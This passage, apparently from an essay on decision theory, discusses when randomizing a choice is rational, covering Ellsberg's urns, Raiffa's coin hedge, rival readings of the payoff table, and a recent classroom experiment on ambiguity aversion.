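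A driver who cannot remember earlier signs cannot carry out that plan. Always stopping costs 28.1 and always skipping costs 70, but skipping each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of about 27.4, lower than either. The averaging argument still holds for complete sequences of stops and skips, since some fixed sequence is at least as good as the random policy, but the forgetful driver cannot follow that sequence. The random policy requires a fresh toss at each sign, because a single toss between "always stop" and "always skip" could never produce a mixture of stops and skips.

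In Icard's other example, an observer has to learn whether a coin lands heads 99 per cent or 90 per cent of the time. The two are equally likely at the start, and the observer can remember only their current guess. Without randomizing, their best strategy is to guess 99 until the first tail and then guess 90 forever. After 100 tosses they are right 68 per cent of the time, but by 500 tosses they do little better than chance, because even the 99 per cent coin has almost certainly produced a tail. If they instead switch back to 99 with a probability of about 3 per cent after each later head, they are right about 77 per cent of the time in the long run. In both examples the chooser knows all the relevant odds. Randomizing makes up for missing memory, and Icard says that this rationale is unrelated to whether the chooser has a prior.

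### Breaking ties

Expected-utility theory permits a coin toss between equally good acts, but some risk-averse choosers should refuse one. Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, examines the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory. In that theory, a gamble's value is the value of its worst result plus each possible improvement multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, the function might be the square of the chance, so an improvement with a one-in-four chance counts for only one sixteenth of its full value.

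Doody's example is a horse with a 25 per cent chance of winning. A bet on the horse yields 4 if it wins and 2 if it loses, while a bet against it yields 1 if it wins and 3 if it loses. With the squared function, the first bet is worth 2 + 2/16 and the second is worth 1 + 2 × 9/16, so both come to 2.125. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them can yield 1, 2, 3 or 4 and is worth only 2.03125, so the cautious bettor may choose either bet but may not toss a coin to decide.

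Doody counts this against the theory, since tossing a coin to break a tie seems reasonable, and the toss has the same average and variance as each bet. The example does not concern ignorance, because the bettor has a probability for every outcome. The bettor's position after the toss is also the opposite of the farmer's, because whichever way the coin lands, the bettor ends up with something they value more than the toss.

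## Whether a coin toss removes ambiguity

The two closed boxes on page 279 of *Games and Decisions* pose the same problem as an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns. Urn I holds 100 balls, of which an unknown number, from 0 to 100, are red and the rest are black. Urn II holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Somebody draws one ball at random, and a correct bet on its colour pays $100.

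Most of the people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on in either urn. But they preferred Urn II whether the bet had to be on red or on black. No probabilities fit these answers. Preferring Urn II for red implies that red has a chance below one half in Urn I, and preferring it for black implies the same for black, yet the two chances must add up to one. A minority preferred Urn I both times, which conflicts with expected utility in the same way. Ellsberg's explanation was that Urn I was ambiguous, meaning that people had little confidence in any single estimate of what it contained.

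### Raiffa's coin

Raiffa replied the same year. Suppose somebody has already drawn the ball from Urn I and is hiding it. The bettor tosses a fair coin and bets on red if it lands heads and black if it lands tails. As with the two boxes, this gives an even chance of winning whichever colour the hidden ball is, which is the same chance Urn II offers. Raiffa used this hedge to argue against ambiguity aversion, since nobody who can toss a coin should pay extra to bet on Urn II.

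Raiffa tried the argument on classes at Harvard Business School and on graduate students of statistics. According to Ellsberg, most students at first offered far more for a bet on Urn II than for one on Urn I, for example $35 against $5, even though they could pick the colour for either bet. After Raiffa pointed out that they could pick the colour by tossing a coin, they eventually offered the same for both.

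Ellsberg answered in the eighth chapter of *Risk, Ambiguity and Decision*, his dissertation, submitted in 1962 and published in 2001. He accepted the hedge, which even ranks above a direct bet on either color under his own decision rule. Suppose a bettor values $100 at 10 units of utility and nothing at 0. The bettor's best guess is that red and black are equally likely, but any chance of red between 1/4 and 3/4 seems reasonable. Ellsberg's rule takes a weighted average of the expected utility under the best guess and the lowest expected utility in the range, with weights that depend on how much the bettor trusts the guess. With equal weights, a bet on red from Urn I is worth (5 + 2.5)/2 = 3.75, and so is a bet on black. Tossing a fair coin to choose the color has an expected utility of 5 for every chance of red in the range, so its value under the rule is also 5.

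Ellsberg objected that his subjects never had the option of choosing a colour by coin toss. They compared a bet on red from Urn I with a bet on red from Urn II, and a toss that selects black is useless to somebody who can only bet on red. He guessed that Raiffa's students would go back to offering about $5 for a bet on red alone, which Raiffa had not tested. The coin toss shows that the freedom to bet on either colour in Urn I is worth as much as a bet on Urn II, but it doesn't show that either bet is worth that much by itself. The objection also matters outside the classroom, because somebody who can invest in an untested drug usually has no equally easy way to bet on its failure.

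Raiffa had another argument that does not rely on a free choice of colour. It uses Ellsberg's second example, an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on yellow. They also prefer a bet on "yellow or black" to a bet on "red or black". Raiffa offered them two lotteries:

- Option A: a coin toss between the two bets they prefer, red on heads and "yellow or black" on tails.
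- Option B: a coin toss between the two bets they reject, yellow on heads and "red or black" on tails.

Option A looks better because either side of the coin leads to a preferred bet. But whatever colour the ball is, each option pays $100 on one side of the coin and nothing on the other, so their odds are identical. Raiffa wrote, "Something must give!", and he thought people should give up their original preferences.

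Ellsberg instead gave up the step that Raiffa considered safest, the inference that A is better than B. Raiffa had said that A wins "by strict dominance", but *Games and Decisions* defines dominance by comparing acts in each state. A state here is a combination of a ball and a side of the coin, and if the ball is red and the coin lands tails, B pays and A does not. Raiffa's inference therefore requires the extra assumption that preferences between bets carry over to lotteries with those bets as prizes, which is much like Rubin's postulate. Ellsberg himself had called a version of that assumption "almost impregnable" in 1954.

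### Regret after the toss

The statistician John Pratt raised a related objection in a letter to Ellsberg. In a slightly simplified version, a coin will decide whether you bet on red or on black, and you must choose the urn beforehand. Before the toss, both urns give you an even chance. But once the coin has landed, you will have a bet on one colour, and by Ellsberg's account you would rather have that bet on Urn II. Pratt thought it unreasonable to make a decision you will soon regret, so you seem forced to choose Urn II.

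Ellsberg replied that he would not regret it. If the coin gave him red from Urn I, he would not pay a dollar to switch to Urn II, because he would know that the coin had been equally likely to give him black. He might pay the dollar if somebody had simply offered him red from Urn I. He imagined two sealed envelopes, each holding a ticket for one of the colours. A bettor might pay $30 for an envelope without knowing how the seller had picked it, and $40 if the seller had picked it by tossing a coin. After opening the $40 envelope, the bettor need not be willing to pay even ten cents to exchange the ticket. Ellsberg said that this had nothing to do with suspecting the seller of cheating.

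To support the reply, he said he would give long odds that, over many bets chosen by a coin, his share of wins would be very close to a particular figure. He would not give such odds for a long series of bets on red from urns like Urn I. He suspected that some statisticians prefer random samples because they can then say with confidence how well a procedure will perform on average over many studies.

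This helps the bettor with the opened envelope less. The average is predictable across all the tossed bets taken together. But among the bets where the coin selected red, the share of wins is as uncertain as ever, and the bettor now holds one of those bets.

### Two ways to read the same table

The disagreement comes down to how one reads a table with four cells.

| | Heads: bet on red | Tails: bet on black |
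|---|---|---|
| Red ball | $100 | $0 |
| Black ball | $0 | $100 |

Raiffa reads across the rows and concludes that the unknown mix of balls no longer matters, since each ball gives an even chance of $100. Pratt objects that the ambiguity remains in each column, because the bettor has a bet on red with unknown odds after heads and a bet on black with unknown odds after tails.

Both readings give the same number for an expected-utility maximizer. They differ under maxmin expected utility, which values a bet at its lowest expected utility over a range of probabilities. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the chance of red lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Across the rows, the toss wins with probability 1/2 whatever the chance of red, so its lowest expected utility is 1/2. Down the columns, each bet has a lowest expected utility of 1/4, so their average is also 1/4. The column reading uses a chance of red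 of 1/4 after heads and 3/4 after tails, even though the coin cannot change the contents of the urn. A defender of this reading can reply that these are two separate cautious valuations, and that the bettor will face one of those bets.

In Raiffa's story, the ball is drawn before the coin is tossed, which makes the row reading feel natural. Battigalli and colleagues argue that the order doesn't matter if the chooser is committed to the selected act, because each state then yields the same odds either way. The order can still matter to somebody who is free to reconsider when the coin lands.

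### Ambiguity aversion as a liking for mixtures

In 1989 the economist David Schmeidler made the row reading part of a definition of uncertainty aversion. His condition, much like Milnor's convexity axiom, requires that mixing two equally good acts never make the chooser worse off. Schmeidler's acts assign each state a lottery with known odds, and he mixes these lotteries state by state. Mixing a bet on red with a bet on black therefore gives an even chance of the prize whichever ball is drawn.

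Battigalli and colleagues translate this condition into Luce and Raiffa's mixed acts, where it concerns an actual coin toss between two options. They treat the draw from the unknown urn as a version of the page 279 table. They accept Raiffa's claim that the toss is as good as a known even chance, and also Ellsberg's claim that a known even chance is better than betting on either colour alone. On their account, an ambiguity-averse person should want Raiffa's hedge, so the hedge is not an argument against ambiguity aversion. They keep the usual independence requirement for lotteries with known odds but drop it for mixed acts in general, because there it would rule out hedging.

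The translation requires choosers to be indifferent between mixed acts that give the same odds of each outcome in every state. That is reasonable for people who care only about outcomes and must act on the coin's result. But it already assumes the row reading, so it cannot persuade anyone who reads the table by columns.

### How much a chooser trusts the coin

Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, allows for both readings. Saito gives each chooser a number δ between 0 and 1, which represents the chooser's belief that randomizing removes the effects of ambiguity. If W is the lowest expected utility over the chooser's range of probabilities, a random choice among several acts is worth

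δ × W(the acts mixed state by state) + (1 − δ) × (the average of W over the separate acts).

A set of options is worth as much as the best random choice from it. With the chance of red between 1/4 and 3/4, a free choice of colour is worth δ/2 + (1 − δ)/4, or 1/4 + δ/4. This is 1/2 for somebody with δ = 1, the same as Urn II, and falls to 1/4 for somebody with δ = 0, the same as a bet on one colour. If the experimenter fixes the colour, the bet is worth 1/4 whatever δ is. In these terms, Raiffa's lesson raised his students' δ to 1, while Ellsberg's original questions did not involve δ.

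This creates a problem for experiments that let people pick their own colour, as many do. Suppose one person thinks the chance of red is between 0.25 and 0.75 and has δ = 0.8, while another thinks it is between 0.4 and 0.6 and has δ = 0. The first gives up 0.05 to switch to Urn II and the second gives up 0.1, so the second looks more averse to ambiguity despite being more certain about the urn. An experimenter can separate the two effects by also offering bets on a fixed colour.

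Saito says either belief is legitimate. But δ is an unusual belief, because two people can agree about the coin, the urn and the payoff in every cell of the table and still have different values of δ. No further fact about the urn would show which of them is right.

Saito cites two results that limit when anyone could observe a preference for randomizing. Christoph Kuzmics showed that people who can randomize in their heads, can commit to the result and believe that this removes ambiguity will behave as if they were neutral towards ambiguity. If they can choose the colour, they pay nothing extra for Urn II, like someone who thinks red and black are equally likely. Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey showed that a dynamically consistent person, who still wants to follow the original plan as events unfold, has no preference for randomizing. The same difficulty arises for the farmer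 who wants to toss again once the device has selected a crop. Ellsberg avoided it only by letting a ticket's history affect its value.

Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, describe a chooser who may dislike the toss. One bet pays if it is at least 20°C in Athens and another pays if it is at least 20°C in Beijing, and the chooser knows little about either city. A coin toss between the bets leaves the chooser with an ambiguous bet either way, and now both temperatures matter instead of one. In their model, the chooser can narrow the range of probabilities through mental effort. Suppose either bet is worth 25 without any thought and 35 after thinking about its city, and the effort subtracts 4, for a net value of 31. Before a coin toss, the chooser has to think about both cities to get 35, which subtracts 8, so the toss is worth only 27.

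The same chooser likes randomization after the state is settled, because it evens out the payoffs across states. They dislike an earlier toss only if they have to do their thinking before the coin lands. Someone who could wait for the result would think about only one city and value the toss at 31.

### A 49 per cent bet against a 50 per cent coin

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested Raiffa's argument on students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Box A held 49 white and 51 red balls. Box B held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown ratio. Each student placed a single bet on white, green or yellow, but not red, and won $10 if it was right. The researchers allowed only one choice because people can use a series of choices as a hedge.

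An expected-utility maximizer never bets on white, because either green or yellow must have a chance of at least 50 per cent. An ambiguity-averse person may well prefer white, whose chance is known to be 49 per cent. In some sessions the researchers added a fourth option, in which a student monitor drew the balls and then tossed a coin to decide whether the bet was on green or yellow. This option is binding and wins with probability 50 per cent whichever ball comes out of Box B. When it is available, standard models of ambiguity aversion also rule out betting on white.

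Some students first watched short videos that presented the two readings of the table without recommending a choice. On one reading, the coin bet wins half the time whatever the colour of the ball, while on the other, its chance of winning is uncertain whatever the result of the toss. In sessions without the fourth option, the videos described an imaginary coin. The researchers collected 364 choices.

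| Videos watched | Chose white, no coin option | Chose white, coin option available | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% of 58 | 37% of 54 | 26% |
| By ball colour | 27% of 44 | 29% of 48 | 67% |
| By coin result | Not tested | 41% of 44 | 41% |
| Both | 58% of 60 | 23% of 56 | 55% |

Without videos, offering the coin made no clear difference to how many students chose white (p = 0.40). After both videos, 23 per cent chose white when the coin was available, against 58 per cent when it was not (p < 0.001). Kuzmics and colleagues take this as support for ambiguity aversion as a standard that people endorse on reflection, because the videos moved choices towards white where ambiguity aversion allows it and away from white where it does not. They acknowledge that they thought of this comparison only after seeing the data. The evidence for each change on its own is also weaker than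 the evidence for the contrast. With the coin, the fall from 37 to 23 per cent has a p-value of 0.057, and a test for any change without the coin gives 0.142.

The students seem to have done little randomizing in their heads. After the video about ball colours, 24 bet on green and only 8 on yellow, the same numbers as in the larger group that saw no video. If they were tossing imaginary coins, the coins were probably not fair. Under Saito's formula, somebody might also reject an imaginary coin because, with a range of 1/4 to 3/4, it beats a known 49 per cent chance only if δ is above 0.96.

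Earlier experiments had offered the hedge without explaining it. According to Kuzmics and colleagues, Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler (2011) and two other teams found that very few people chose it, and that more people chose an option that was worse whatever the state. Aurélien Baillon, Yoram Halevy and Chen Li (2022) found a larger effect. About half of their subjects made Ellsberg's choice without randomization, compared with 25 to 29 per cent with it. People in these studies did not seem to care whether the randomization came before or after the draw, which is a problem for any model that relies on the order, including Akita and Nakamura's.

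### What laboratory choices can show

Most people may make the same mistake, so counting choices cannot establish that a choice is rational. Kuzmics and colleagues therefore use a standard that Ellsberg also accepted: a choice has normative appeal for a person who still makes it after careful reflection. An experiment can partly test this. The videos changed no payoffs or probabilities, so anyone who chose differently because of them had probably not fully understood the options before. The share choosing the coin rose from 26 to 67 per cent after one explanation, so it is risky to treat the first figure as a settled preference.

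It is harder to know when reflection is complete. In sessions without the coin option, 27 per cent chose white after one video and 58 per cent after two, and a third explanation might have changed the figure again. In the same sessions, 17 per cent of students said the videos had made their preferences less clear, compared with 3 per cent when the coin was available.

At least 23 per cent of the students who watched both videos still chose white when they could have chosen the coin. That is a mistake for anyone who accepts the row reading, because the coin has the better odds whichever ball comes out. The experiment can show how many people find each video persuasive, but not whether they ought to accept that reading. The students who watched both had heard the main argument on each side and still disagreed.
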